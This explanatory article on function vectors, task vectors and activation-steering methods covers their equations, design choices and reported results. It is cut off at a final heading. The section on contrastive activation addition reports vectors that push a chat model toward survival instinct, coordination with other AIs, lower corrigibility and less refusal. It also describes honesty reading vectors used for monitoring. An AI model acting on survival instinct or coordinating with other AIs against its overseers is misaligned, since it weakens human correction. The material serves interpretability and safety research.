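# Function vectors and in-context vectors, and their relation to activation steering

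## How a vector added inside a language model can change its output

Function vectors and in-context vectors are lists of numbers that researchers compute from a language model's internal activations and add back into the model while it runs. With a function vector added, a model can perform a task, such as giving the opposite of a word, even though its prompt contains no examples of that task. Researchers use in-context vectors for broader changes, such as making text less toxic. Both came from research in late 2023 on how language models learn a task from examples in the prompt. Activation steering is the older and wider practice of adding a vector to a model's activations to change its output. In one form, called activation addition, researchers compute the vector from the difference between two contrasting prompts.

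These operations look almost the same when written down, but researchers mostly developed them to answer different questions and may not have found the same thing. Judging whether they did requires some detail about how a language model computes.

### Layers that add

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The models discussed here are transformers, which turn each token of the prompt into a vector and pass the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters that is often used in this research, has 28 layers, and the largest Llama 2 has 80.

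A layer does not replace the vector it receives. It adds something to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, built their description of the transformer around this fact. Their term "residual stream" means the running vector at each token position, to which every layer adds its output. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the change at the last token of the prompt as

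$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the output of the layer's multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one position at a time, and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of the layer's $j$th attention head.

Attention heads are the components that move information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head computes a weight for each position, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the result to the stream at the current position. GPT-J has 16 heads in each layer, for a total of 448. The heads in a layer work independently, and their outputs are added together. Function vectors depend on this because it lets a researcher remove one head's contribution from the total, study it, or replace it with another.

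After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream at the last position by an output matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. The logit lens applies the same output step to a vector from an earlier layer to get a ranking of tokens. The ranking shows information that can be recovered from the vector, but the model may not use that information in its computation, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal mechanisms of neural networks.

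Suppose we add a vector $v$, multiplied by a strength $\alpha$, to the stream at some middle layer. Elhage and colleagues point out that what a component adds stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it. So $\alpha v$ normally reaches the output matrix. If we ignore the rescaling that models apply along the way, it directly changes the score of each token $w$ by $\alpha\,(u_w \cdot v)$, where $u_w$ is that token's row in the output matrix. This direct effect is the same for every prompt. The vector also has an indirect effect, because it changes the input to every later layer. Those layers are nonlinear, so their outputs can change in ways that depend on the rest of the prompt.

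An added vector that only raises the scores of capital cities' names by a fixed amount might be enough to get "Paris" after "France", if the model already scores Paris above other capitals in that context. It is much harder to see how a fixed boost could produce both "sad" after "happy" and "small" after "large". For that, the vector would have to trigger a computation in the later layers that takes the query word as input.

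The usual explanation for why a single direction can be meaningful is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in activation space, so adding more of that direction strengthens the concept's influence on the output. Barez and colleagues regard this as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They cite successful steering along single directions as evidence for it and features that spread over several interacting subspaces as evidence against it.

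### Two questions from 2023

In-context learning means performing a task from examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's weights. Given the prompt "hot → cold, tall → short, early → late, happy →", a capable model continues with "sad". The prompt contains no instruction to give opposites, and the model no longer interprets the arrow this way once the prompt is gone. Each input-output pair is a demonstration, and the last word is the query. Todd and colleagues write the whole prompt as $[(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_N,y_N),x_q]$, with $N=3$ in this example.

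Two kinds of prompt serve as controls. A zero-shot prompt contains only the query, "happy →". A shuffled-label prompt keeps the demonstrations but mixes up their outputs, as in "hot → late, tall → cold, early → short, happy →". This preserves the words and the format but removes all or most of the task. Todd and colleagues tested GPT-J on six simple tasks, counting only queries that it answers correctly after ten proper demonstrations. It answered 5.5% of these correctly on zero-shot prompts and 39.1% on shuffled-label prompts. Wrong demonstrations evidently still help a good deal, presumably because they show what kind of word should come next. Zero-shot prompts are therefore a harder test of a vector than shuffled-label prompts.

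The model predicts its next token using only the residual stream at the last position, so the effect of the three demonstrations must reach that position in some form by the final layer. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) asked how the model uses the demonstrations and the query to produce the output, and whether it first condenses the demonstrations into something that doesn't depend on the query. More generally, researchers studying in-context learning wanted to know how a model represents a task that its prompt demonstrates.

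Activation steering began as a way to change a model's behaviour without retraining it, by adding a vector at run time and leaving its weights unchanged. Steering researchers mostly worked on behavioural tasks, meaning broad changes in tone or conduct, such as getting a model to refuse a request or to stop refusing. Researchers studying in-context learning worked on functional tasks, which have a precise right answer, such as naming a country's capital.

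These aims lead to different standards of success. In an early test, Todd and colleagues averaged the residual stream at layer 12 of GPT-J over many antonym prompts and added that average to zero-shot prompts. The model then produced the right antonym 24.3% of the time. This result is evidence that the averaged state encodes the task, but the method is a poor way to get antonyms out of GPT-J, and putting three demonstrations in the prompt would be easier. Someone interested only in control, meanwhile, could be content with a vector that works even if nobody understands why.

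### Replacing an activation or adding to it

Hendel and colleagues used patching, which replaces an activation with one recorded in another run, instead of adding a vector. They recorded the residual stream at the final arrow of a prompt with demonstrations. They then ran the model on a prompt containing only a new query and an arrow, and overwrote the stream at that arrow with the recorded one, at the same layer. They note that the second prompt could end in any token, since the patch overrides it.

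Patching sets $h$ to a recorded activation $a$, while steering sets $h$ to $h + \alpha v$. A patch can also be written as an addition, because $a = h + (a - h)$, but the added vector $a - h$ differs for every prompt and cancels $h$ exactly. The patch therefore erases any information about the query that the last position held by that layer, and heads in later layers must read it again from the query's own position, which the patch doesn't change. A steering vector has to work alongside the existing contents of the stream. It also needs a suitable size, which a recorded activation already has because it comes from a real run of the model.

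Replacing a model's hidden state may have a very different effect from adding a vector to it. Hendel and colleagues replaced the state with one from a prompt with demonstrations, which preserved around 80 to 90% of the accuracy of ordinary in-context learning. When Todd and colleagues added the averaged state to GPT-J on zero-shot prompts, accuracy over their six tasks rose only from 5.5% to 9.5%. The experiments are hard to compare because they used different tasks and chose the layer differently, but a successful replacement does not guarantee that adding the same vector would have any effect. Todd and colleagues use both operations. They replace the outputs of single attention heads to find out which heads matter, then add the sum of those heads' average outputs, called the function vector, to the residual stream.

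Every method of this kind also involves four choices:

- Prompts. An average over prompts of one kind keeps everything that those prompts have in common, including their format. Steering researchers often use a difference in means instead, the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another, which removes what the two sets share.
- Layer. Hendel and colleagues tried the possible layers on a development set and kept the best, which fell at a similar intermediate depth in LLaMA models of three sizes. Todd and colleagues fixed theirs at about a third of the way up for their main comparison: layer 9 in GPT-J, 15 in GPT-NeoX and 26 in the largest Llama 2.
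- Token position. Both groups used the last token of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. For answers several tokens long, Todd and colleagues went on adding the vector at every token the model generated.
- Strength. This is the multiplier $\alpha$ in steering. Barez and colleagues recommend checking whether a steering vector's effect is stable across strengths and what side effects it has.

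Searching over any of these can raise the reported score. If researchers search thoroughly for one method but use default settings for the other, comparing the two gives little information about the vectors.

### Two meanings of "task vector"

The state that Hendel and colleagues patch in is their "task vector". The term was already taken. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, had used it for a difference between two sets of weights. They fine-tune a model on task $t$, subtract the weights it had before, and obtain

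$$\tau_t = \theta^t_{\mathrm{ft}} - \theta_{\mathrm{pre}}, \qquad \theta_{\mathrm{new}} = \theta + \lambda\tau_t$$

where $\lambda$ is a scaling term that they tune on held-out data. Adding $\tau_t$ to a model improves it at the task, and subtracting it does the reverse. In one experiment they fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on toxic comments and then subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. The share of toxic text in its output fell from 4.8% to 0.8%, with only a slight loss in its ability to predict ordinary text.

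A weight-space task vector has one entry for each model parameter, which means billions in a model the size of GPT-J. Making one requires fine-tuning, and once added to the weights, it affects every prompt. An activation-space task vector has only one entry for each dimension of the residual stream, and the model produces it in a single run. Hendel and colleagues say in a footnote that they reuse the term "task vector" because the motivation is similar. According to Todd and colleagues, earlier methods, including weight-space task vectors, create a representation of a task, whereas function vectors already exist inside the model and only need to be extracted.

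Both meanings are still in use. *Efficient Model Editing with Task-Localized Sparse Fine-tuning* (2025) uses the weight-space sense, adding and subtracting task vectors in image and text models. Ilharco and colleagues also describe their weight-space method as steering neural networks, so a keyword search for "steering" and "task vector" will turn up work that doesn't modify activations. From here on, "task vector" means the hidden state at the last prompt token that encodes the demonstrated task.

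### Four tests of convergence

Related questions are sometimes studied in separate literatures. According to Barez and colleagues, early research on the internals of neural networks developed in both language processing and computer vision, sometimes with similar techniques. Researchers often treated these as separate lines of work, but they increasingly converged under the name of mechanistic interpretability. Citations, methods, evaluations and explanations can each be used to check whether research on in-context learning and research on steering have also converged. They may have converged in some of these respects but not others.

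Citations are the easiest evidence to check, but also the weakest. The result is positive if papers on each side build on or dispute a specific finding from the other. If they don't cite the other side, or mention it only in passing, the result is negative or close to it. Todd and colleagues name seven papers on changing model behaviour through activations, all in one sentence of their related-work section, which shows that they knew of this work but little more.

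For methods, a positive result would be one field borrowing from the other and crediting the source. For example, steering researchers might extract their vectors from a few selected attention heads, or in-context-learning researchers might start subtracting activations on contrasting prompts. The result is negative if each field keeps to its own methods. Similarity alone should count for little, because averaging activations is such a natural step that two groups can easily arrive at it independently.

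Shared evaluations would test function vectors and steering vectors in the same model, on the same tasks, with the same scoring and a comparable search for settings. If researchers keep testing function vectors on antonyms and capitals, and steering vectors on toxicity or refusal, the results for one method won't show how well the other works.

A shared explanation is the hardest of the four to establish. It would have to identify the same components, or the same route from the added vector to the output, and its predictions would have to hold for both kinds of vector. For example, if steering vectors act through the attention heads that carry function vectors, disabling those heads should weaken steering. Evidence of different routes would be a negative result, and so would two accounts that each cover only their own cases. Showing that both kinds of vector change the output is not enough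 to establish a shared explanation. Barez and colleagues caution that successful steering shows causal influence without explaining the mechanism, because a vector may alter several features at once or work through an unintended path. The question remains open where nobody has run the experiment.

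## Steering behaviour with contrasting prompts, 2022 to 2025

### Searching for a vector with gradients

The first steering vectors for language models came out of gradient descent, the procedure that also trains a model's weights. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, wanted to know whether a model could produce any chosen sentence without fine-tuning. Two of them worked at the Allen Institute for AI and one at Arrive Bio, and they presented the work as a contribution to controllable text generation. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters and 12 layers. For each target sentence $x$ they began with a random vector $z$, added it to the model's hidden states, and adjusted it to make the sentence as probable as possible:

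$$\hat z = \arg\max_z \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, z)$$

The model's weights stayed fixed. Given only a start-of-text token and the finished vector, GPT-2 then wrote out the sentence. Adding the vector in layer 6 at the first step only gave a score of 99.8 on BLEU, which measures word overlap from 0 to 100. Vectors added to the input embeddings scored 34, and vectors added just before the output matrix scored 6.7. The last result makes sense because a vector added that late can only shift each token's score by a fixed amount, which does little to produce a particular sequence of words.

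Each of these vectors belongs to one sentence. To change a general property, Subramani and colleagues found vectors for 100 positive and 100 negative Yelp reviews, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They then added this difference to the vector for a new sentence at various strengths. At a strength of 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty". In the other direction, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about bitter taste at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant" at 2. Subramani and colleagues were therefore already using difference in means as a steering method in 2022, but they averaged optimised vectors rather than activations the model produces by itself.

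Hernandez, Li and Andreas (2023), in *Inspecting and Editing Knowledge Representations in Language Models*, also learned their directions. Their technique, REMEDI, finds encodings of factual attributes such as "is a lawyer". Researchers can use these encodings to insert a fact, correct an error or predict when the model will generate incoherent text.

Optimisation takes a lot of compute because every step needs a backward pass through the model, and the method of Subramani and colleagues needs a new search for every vector. In *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) gave this as a main reason for avoiding optimisation. Their method needs only forward passes, so it works on any machine that can run the model, and they found most of their example vectors within minutes. Their vectors are also better evidence of how the model represents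 things, because they are recorded from its own activations. Gradient search can return any vector that produces the wanted output, including one the model would never produce itself.

### Subtracting one prompt from another

Turner and colleagues presented activation addition in a 2023 forum post and then in a paper, which they later revised and extended to newer models. Turner was an independent researcher, and his co-authors included people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the University of Bristol and Anthropic. They said they wanted to draw out abilities that prompting and fine-tuning leave unused. They also hoped the method could make models safer while preserving their overall capabilities.

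The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a prompt $p_+$ that expresses the wanted property and a prompt $p_-$ that expresses its opposite or nothing in particular. Pad the shorter one with spaces until both have the same number of tokens.
2. Run the model on each prompt and record the residual stream just before layer $l$, at every token position.
3. Subtract: $h_A = h_+ - h_-$. The result has one vector for each token position.
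4. Run the model on the user's prompt as far as layer $l$, add $c\,h_A$ to the stream starting at position $a$, and let the remaining layers run as usual.

The injection coefficient $c$ is the strength that the first section called $\alpha$. Turner and colleagues tuned $c$ and $l$ by search and fixed $a$ at the front of the prompt.

Suppose $p_+$ is "Love", $p_-$ is "Hate", and the user's prompt is "I hate you because", with "Love" and "Hate" assumed to be one token each. GPT-2 receives a start-of-text token before every prompt. Activations depend only on the current and earlier positions, so the start token has the same activations in both runs and its difference is zero. The remaining difference is a single vector, the activations on "Love" minus those on "Hate", with 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL. The subtraction cancels anything the two runs have in common, such as the presence of one capitalised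 word right after the start token. The researcher adds $c$ times this vector to the activations at "I", the first word of the user's prompt.

Without steering, GPT-2-XL continued the prompt with "you are the most disgusting thing I have ever seen." With steering, it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." Turner and colleagues chose the most striking of three attempts for demonstrations like this one. They also list failures, such as a completion that stayed hostile when they subtracted a blank prompt instead of "Hate".

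The method adds the vector at the first position of the prompt, but the model predicts the continuation from the last position. The direct effect described earlier, a fixed change in every token's score, therefore can't reach the continuation. Attention heads in the layers after $l$ have to carry the vector's influence to the last position. Function vectors don't have this restriction because they are added at the last token.

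Turner and colleagues tested whether activation addition just inserts an extra word into the prompt. They used a vector for "Anger" minus "Calm", which makes GPT-2-XL's completions angrier when they record and add it at layer 20. When they instead added the difference between the two words' input embeddings at layer 20, they saw little or no anger. A difference recorded at layer 2 gave noticeably angrier text but worked less well than the original vector. Early activations are smaller, which may account for part of the gap, but the results suggest that the vector's effect depends on what the first 20 layers compute from the words.

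### How far activation addition changed the output

In the best-known result, Turner and colleagues subtracted GPT-2-XL's activations on a space from those on "weddings" and added the difference, with $c=1$, to its activations on the prompt "I went up to my friend and said". They then measured how many completions contained wedding-related words. Without steering, about 2% did. Adding the vector at the first layer already had an effect. The effect peaked at layer 6, where over 90% of completions contained such words, and declined at later layers.

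This test is lenient because a single mention of a bride counts as success. In a broader test, they made one-word vectors for a range of topics and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each completion was relevant. With $c=2$, relevance rose by 5 to 20% on every topic except art, a much smaller effect than in the wedding test.

Stronger evidence comes from perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At layer 16, the wedding vector multiplied GPT-2-XL's perplexity by 0.875 on sentences about weddings and by 0.994 on other sentences. Putting the word "weddings" in front of each sentence multiplied it by 0.890 and 1.132, respectively. The word improved predictions on wedding sentences about as much as the vector did, but it worsened them on other sentences, which the vector barely affected.

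To test the effect on toxicity, Turner and colleagues used the "Love" minus "Hate" vector on 1,000 prompts from a standard test set and scored the continuations with Perspective, an automated toxicity rater. Steering lowered the toxicity score of OPT, an open model with 6.7 billion parameters, from 0.134 to 0.112, but raised its disfluency score from 8.9 to 13.8. Using an instruction in the prompt instead raised the toxicity score to 0.200. These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters scored 0.114 without steering, nearly as low as steered OPT, and the vector lowered that only to 0.108.

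They also claimed the best result so far at continuing negative film reviews in a positive tone. That claim depends on Llama 3, whose success rate rose from 41.7% to 66.9%. On OPT, the vector reached 56.4%, while a rival method, PREADD, reached 62.4% but produced far less fluent text.

One of the failures Turner and colleagues list was an attempt to give GPT-2-XL a conditional rule. They subtracted "I can say goose" from a sentence about always following the word "goose" with a scream, and the model produced garbled text. Todd and colleagues' function vectors also had to convey rules whose output depends on the input, such as "Give the opposite of the query". A single failed attempt on an old model doesn't show that contrasting prompts can't yield such a vector, but Turner and colleagues' successes were about topic and tone.

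### Shifting selected attention heads

In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) at Harvard independently developed a similar method to make models' answers more truthful. They had noticed that a classifier using LLaMA-7B's activations could distinguish true answers from false ones about 40 percentage points more often than the model gave a true answer. They hoped to narrow this gap by intervening on the activations.

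Their data came from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. They ran the model on each question joined to a true or a false answer and recorded the output of every attention head at the last token. For each head they trained a probe, a linear classifier that predicts from that head's output whether the answer is true. The best probe was right 83.3% of the time on held-out examples, while many did no better than chance. They kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes and shifted only those:

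$$a_{\ell j} \;\longrightarrow\; a_{\ell j} + \alpha\,\sigma_{\ell j}\,Q_{\ell j}\theta_{\ell j}$$

As before, $a_{\ell j}$ is what head $j$ in layer $\ell$ adds to the residual stream. The head's activations lie in a smaller space than the stream, and the matrix $Q_{\ell j}$ maps vectors from that space into the stream. The direction $\theta_{\ell j}$ lies in the smaller space and points towards truthful answers. It is zero for heads outside the chosen 48. The factor $\sigma_{\ell j}$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along that direction, so $\alpha$ gives the size of the shift in standard deviations. Li and colleagues apply the shift at every token the model generates.

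Since the added terms don't depend on the input, they sum to one constant vector per layer, $\alpha\sum_j \sigma_{\ell j}\,Q_{\ell j}\theta_{\ell j}$. This looks much like a function vector, which is also a sum over a few selected heads. But Li and colleagues selected heads with probes, which can find truth-related information in a head even if the model doesn't use it, whereas Todd and colleagues replaced heads' outputs and measured the effect on the answer. Li and colleagues said they did not claim to understand the mechanism.

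The main score multiplies the share of answers that are true by the share that are informative, because a model could be perfectly truthful by always declining to comment. The intervention raised the score from 32.5% to 65.1% on Alpaca, a version of LLaMA fine-tuned to follow instructions. In a test on LLaMA-7B, shifting only the selected heads gave a score of 42.3%, compared with 35.4% for shifting all heads.

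When Li and colleagues limited each method to 5% of the questions, examples in the prompt improved truthfulness more than the intervention did. LLaMA-7B scored 30.5% with neither method, 43.5% with the intervention, 49.5% with examples in the prompt, and 51.4% with both.

### Means, classifiers and principal components

All these methods need a direction, which can be derived from two sets of activations in several ways. Li and colleagues compared some of them on LLaMA-7B, tuning the steering strength separately for each. A random direction scored 31.2%, hardly above the 30.5% without steering. The direction learned by the probe scored 34.8%, and the difference in means scored 42.3%.

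It may seem odd that the direction that classifies best should steer worse. A likely reason is that a classifier solves a different problem. If the true and false activations have means $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ and both follow a normal distribution with the same covariance $\Sigma$, the best linear classifier uses the direction

$$\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ gives little weight to directions in which activations vary widely for unrelated reasons, which helps to tell the two sets apart. But moving a typical "false" activation to where a typical "true" one lies requires adding $\mu_+ - \mu_-$ without this factor.

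Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, found the same pattern for another concept. They looked for a direction in Llama 2 Chat that tracks how pleasant or unpleasant a described situation is. The direction from logistic regression, a standard classifier, ranked situations most accurately, but adding it had little or no effect on the model's text. The difference in means did best over three tests together: ranking situations, changing the text when added, and reducing accuracy when removed from the activations.

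This group was based mainly at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Carnegie Mellon University. Their stated goal was transparency. They proposed to study a network from the top down, through its representations of high-level concepts, rather than neuron by neuron. Half of their programme was steering, and the other half was reading, which means using a direction to detect a concept in the activations.

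Their standard method for honesty runs the model twice on each text, once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to be dishonest. They record the activations and subtract one run's from the other's. They then use principal component analysis to find the direction along which these differences vary most, which they call the reading vector.

To see how this relates to a difference in means, write the difference for pair $i$ as $d_i = \mu + \varepsilon_i$, where $\mu$ is the part that all pairs share and $\varepsilon_i$ is the rest. Principal component analysis normally subtracts the average first, which would remove $\mu$, the very thing one wants. Zou and colleagues avoid this by flipping the sign of every second difference. The average is then close to zero, and the covariance is roughly

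$$\mu\mu^{\top} + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon)$$

If $\mu$ is large compared with the remaining variation, the first principal component points along $\mu$ and the two recipes agree. If the pairs also differ strongly in some irrelevant way, such as length, the component may point along that difference instead. Finding the component requires no labels, which is an advantage. For a concept like pleasantness, Zou and colleagues can subtract activations on pairs of situations without knowing which is more pleasant. They need a few labelled examples afterwards, because a principal component has no sign and either end could be the pleasant one.

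The honesty vector distinguished honest from dishonest instructions with over 90% accuracy on new examples, but it was less effective for steering. On the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat scored 35.9% unsteered, 38.8% with a variant of activation addition and 42.4% with the honesty vector. Two methods that go beyond a fixed vector scored higher. One runs each input under both instructions and recomputes the difference in activations, which takes more than three times the computation, and it scored 54.0%. The other fine-tunes a small set of extra weights to imitate such differences, and it scored 47.5%. A fixed vector evidently captured only part of the effect of the contrasting instructions.

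### Many pairs instead of one

With only one pair of prompts, any accidental difference between them becomes part of the vector. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023), Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, including Turner, dealt with this by averaging over hundreds of pairs. They wanted to control behaviours that matter for AI safety in chat models that had already gone through safety training. Later papers often cite this one as Rimsky and colleagues.

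Each pair consists of the same multiple-choice question followed by a different answer letter. One letter matches the target behaviour and the other its opposite, so the two prompts differ in a single token. The vector is the average difference at that token:

$$v = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_p,\,c_n)\in D} \left[a_L(p,c_p) - a_L(p,c_n)\right]$$

where $a_L$ is the activation at layer $L$, $p$ the question, and $c_p$ and $c_n$ the matching and opposite letters. The letters themselves leave a strong trace in the activations. This trace cancels only if the matching answer is "A" about as often as "B". Panickssery and colleagues add the vector at one layer, unlike in-context vectors, which change every layer, and at every token after the user's prompt. The vector is therefore present at the positions where the model makes its predictions, which was not the case in the "Love" example.

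They tested seven behaviours on 50 held-out questions each. These are their scores for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, where the score is the average probability of the answer that matches the behaviour:

| Behaviour | Vector subtracted | No steering | Vector added | System prompt only | System prompt and vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.54 |
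| Corrigibility (accepting correction) | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 0.52 | 0.87 |
| Myopic reward (preferring quick gains) | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Survival instinct | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Refusal | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

The system prompt in the last two columns is an instruction to show the behaviour. The vector alone beat the instruction alone on four of the seven behaviours, and the two together did best on five. For sycophancy, adding the vector slightly lowered the score, which doesn't fit the paper's claim that the method steers all the tested behaviours consistently. Panickssery and colleagues ran this test at layer 13, but their search found that layers 14 and 15 were usually best for this model, so using one of those layers might have given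 larger effects.

Multiple-choice scores don't show whether a vector changes ordinary text, so GPT-4 also rated answers to open-ended questions. Steering moved all seven behaviours in the intended direction in these answers, though large multipliers made the text worse.

They compared against a system prompt because examples in the prompt had worked less well in their first experiments. Li and colleagues had found examples more effective than their own intervention, but on a different model and a different behaviour. Both groups treated examples as a competing way to control the model and took their vectors from something else.

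*Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) points out that contrastive activation addition adds the same amount regardless of what the model was about to do. If $\hat r$ is the unit vector along the steering direction $r$, the activation's component in that direction goes from $\hat r\cdot h$ to $\hat r\cdot h + \alpha\lVert r\rVert$. A prompt that already strongly evokes refusal ends up with a larger component than one that doesn't, so the same $\alpha$ can lead to different behaviour. Patching would avoid this problem, but it would also overwrite everything else in the state.

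*Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) applies contrastive activation addition to refusal in Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, trying every layer of each. It adds the vector at every token position, including those in the user's prompt. Small changes like this are common, so two papers on "contrastive activation addition" can use slightly different interventions.

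### From a description of a trait to a vector

In all the work so far, someone had to write or collect the contrasting prompts. Chen and colleagues automated this step in 2025 with persona vectors. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, the procedure starts from only a plain-language description of a personality trait. It produces two contrasting groups of activations, and the persona vector is the difference between their means. The arithmetic is the same as in contrastive activation addition, but a new vector requires less human work.

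The purpose is to control and monitor a model's character without retraining it. Adding the vector with a negative $\alpha$ suppresses the trait. Fine-tuning can change a model's personality in unintended ways, and a developer could use the vector to counteract the change while the model runs. For monitoring, the vector is used in the same way that Zou and colleagues use reading vectors.

A later project described in the same book applied Chen and colleagues' procedure to the Big Five, the five dimensions psychologists commonly use to describe personality. The researchers extracted a vector for each end of each dimension, ten in all, and found that they could control several traits at once by adding and subtracting the vectors.

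## Task vectors, October 2023

Hendel and colleagues, at Tel Aviv University and Google, wanted to know what kind of learning takes place when a model picks up a task from its prompt, whereas steering researchers wanted to change what a model does. They took the question from statistical learning theory, where a learner begins with a hypothesis class, a set of functions that share one form and differ only in their parameters. A linear classifier, for example, has the form $h(x;\theta)=\theta\cdot x$, and each choice of $\theta$ gives a different classifier. The learner uses its training examples to choose $\theta$ and can then discard the examples.

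In-context learning need not work this way. Given demonstrations $S$ and a query $x$, the model $T$ outputs $T([S,x])$, which could be any function of $S$ and $x$. The model might do something like nearest-neighbour search, which has no parameters to choose and simply finds the stored example most like the query and answers accordingly. Other researchers had found that transformers trained from scratch on linear regression learn a procedure similar to gradient descent, but they knew in advance which parameters the procedure had to find. Nobody knew what the parameters would be when a large language model translates French or names capitals.

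Hendel and colleagues proposed that the computation splits in two:

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\,\mathcal{A}(S))$$

The "learning algorithm" $\mathcal{A}$ turns the demonstrations into a vector $\theta=\mathcal{A}(S)$, and the "rule application" $f$ uses that vector to answer the query. The hypothesis class is the set of functions $f(\cdot\,;\theta)$ for all possible $\theta$. This split requires that $\mathcal{A}$ ignore the query and that $f$ use the demonstrations only through $\theta$. The transformer architecture guarantees neither, because attention heads at the last position can read both the demonstrations and the query in every layer. The split also implies heavy compression, since in LLaMA 7B the 4,096 entries of $\theta$ would have to hold everything the demonstrations contribute to the answer, however many demonstrations there are.

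### Separating the rule from the query

Their running example is the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a capable model completes with "Yellow". They suggest that the first $L$ layers build up $\theta$ at the last arrow and that the remaining layers apply it. An ordinary run can't confirm this. By layer $L$, the arrow may already hold information about corn, and later layers can still look back at the apple and the lime. They therefore used two runs:

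1. Run the model on "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Plum →" and record the residual stream at the last arrow after layer $L$. "Plum" is a dummy query, so the recorded $\theta$ contains nothing about corn.
2. Run the model on "Corn →" and overwrite the stream at the arrow after layer $L$ with $\theta$. This prompt has no demonstrations for the later layers to read.

If the model now answers "Yellow", it must have got the rule from $\theta$ and the word "corn" from the prompt. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query in the first run instead of using a dummy query, but this worked poorly, perhaps because nothing like it happens when the model processes ordinary text.

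With a dummy query, $\theta$ may contain something about plums, possibly even the answer "purple". That would help to explain why accuracy depends on $L$ and peaked at intermediate layers. If $L$ is too small, the activation at the arrow does not yet encode the rule. If it is too large, the model has already computed "purple" and has few layers left to find the answer for corn. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (Li, Campbell and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) repeated the procedure on the newer Gemma 3 and Qwen3 models and again found that middle layers generally worked best.

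### Accuracy with the vector alone

Hendel and colleagues tested 18 tasks: six on letters and lists, four on translation, four on grammar and word meaning, and four on factual knowledge. All the answers were one token long. They used seven open models, three of them LLaMA models with 7 to 30 billion parameters, three Pythia models with 2.8 to 12 billion, and GPT-J. Patching in the vector preserved about 80 to 90% of ordinary in-context accuracy, as the first section mentioned, while the same prompt without the vector reached only 10 to 20%. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B, as the share of correct answers:

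| Task | Query only | Query and task vector | Query and demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Next letter | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Lowercase to uppercase | 0.00 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 |
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 |

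This model's three averages over all 18 tasks are 15%, 79% and 87%. Most scores are multiples of 2%, which would fit about 50 test queries per task, so where the vector scores slightly higher than the demonstrations, the difference may be chance.

Some individual results were worse than the averages. GPT-J converted uppercase letters to lowercase every time with demonstrations but only 46% of the time with the vector. The smallest Pythia model translated English into Spanish with 76% accuracy from demonstrations and 26% from the vector. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposed counting a task vector as formed only if its accuracy is close to that of in-context learning and higher than zero-shot accuracy. Both of these results would presumably fail the first condition.

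The results on the two alphabet tasks suggest that the vector conveys more than the type of answer to give. Both tasks call for a single letter, so a model given only the type of answer would rarely produce the right one. Even the weak result on previous letters, 0.34, is far above that level. The capitals task is less informative, because a model would already do better if it were told only that the answer is a city. Hendel and colleagues did not test how much the type of answer contributes by patching in states from shuffled-label prompts.

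If $\theta$ represents the task, it should also change little when the demonstrations or the dummy query change. Hendel and colleagues made 50 vectors per task in LLaMA 7B, each from different demonstrations and a different dummy query, and found that vectors for the same task were closer together than vectors for different tasks. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) found that the vectors for a task vary less as the number of demonstrations grows, and that the average of many vectors works better than a single vector.

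However, clustering is weak evidence that the model uses the vector. Li, Campbell and colleagues could identify the task almost perfectly from the activations at every formatting token they examined, such as the "Q" before each question. But when they patched those activations into a zero-shot prompt, accuracy on most tasks stayed near zero. Only activations from the token just before the answer reliably made the model perform the task.

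### Overriding the demonstrated task

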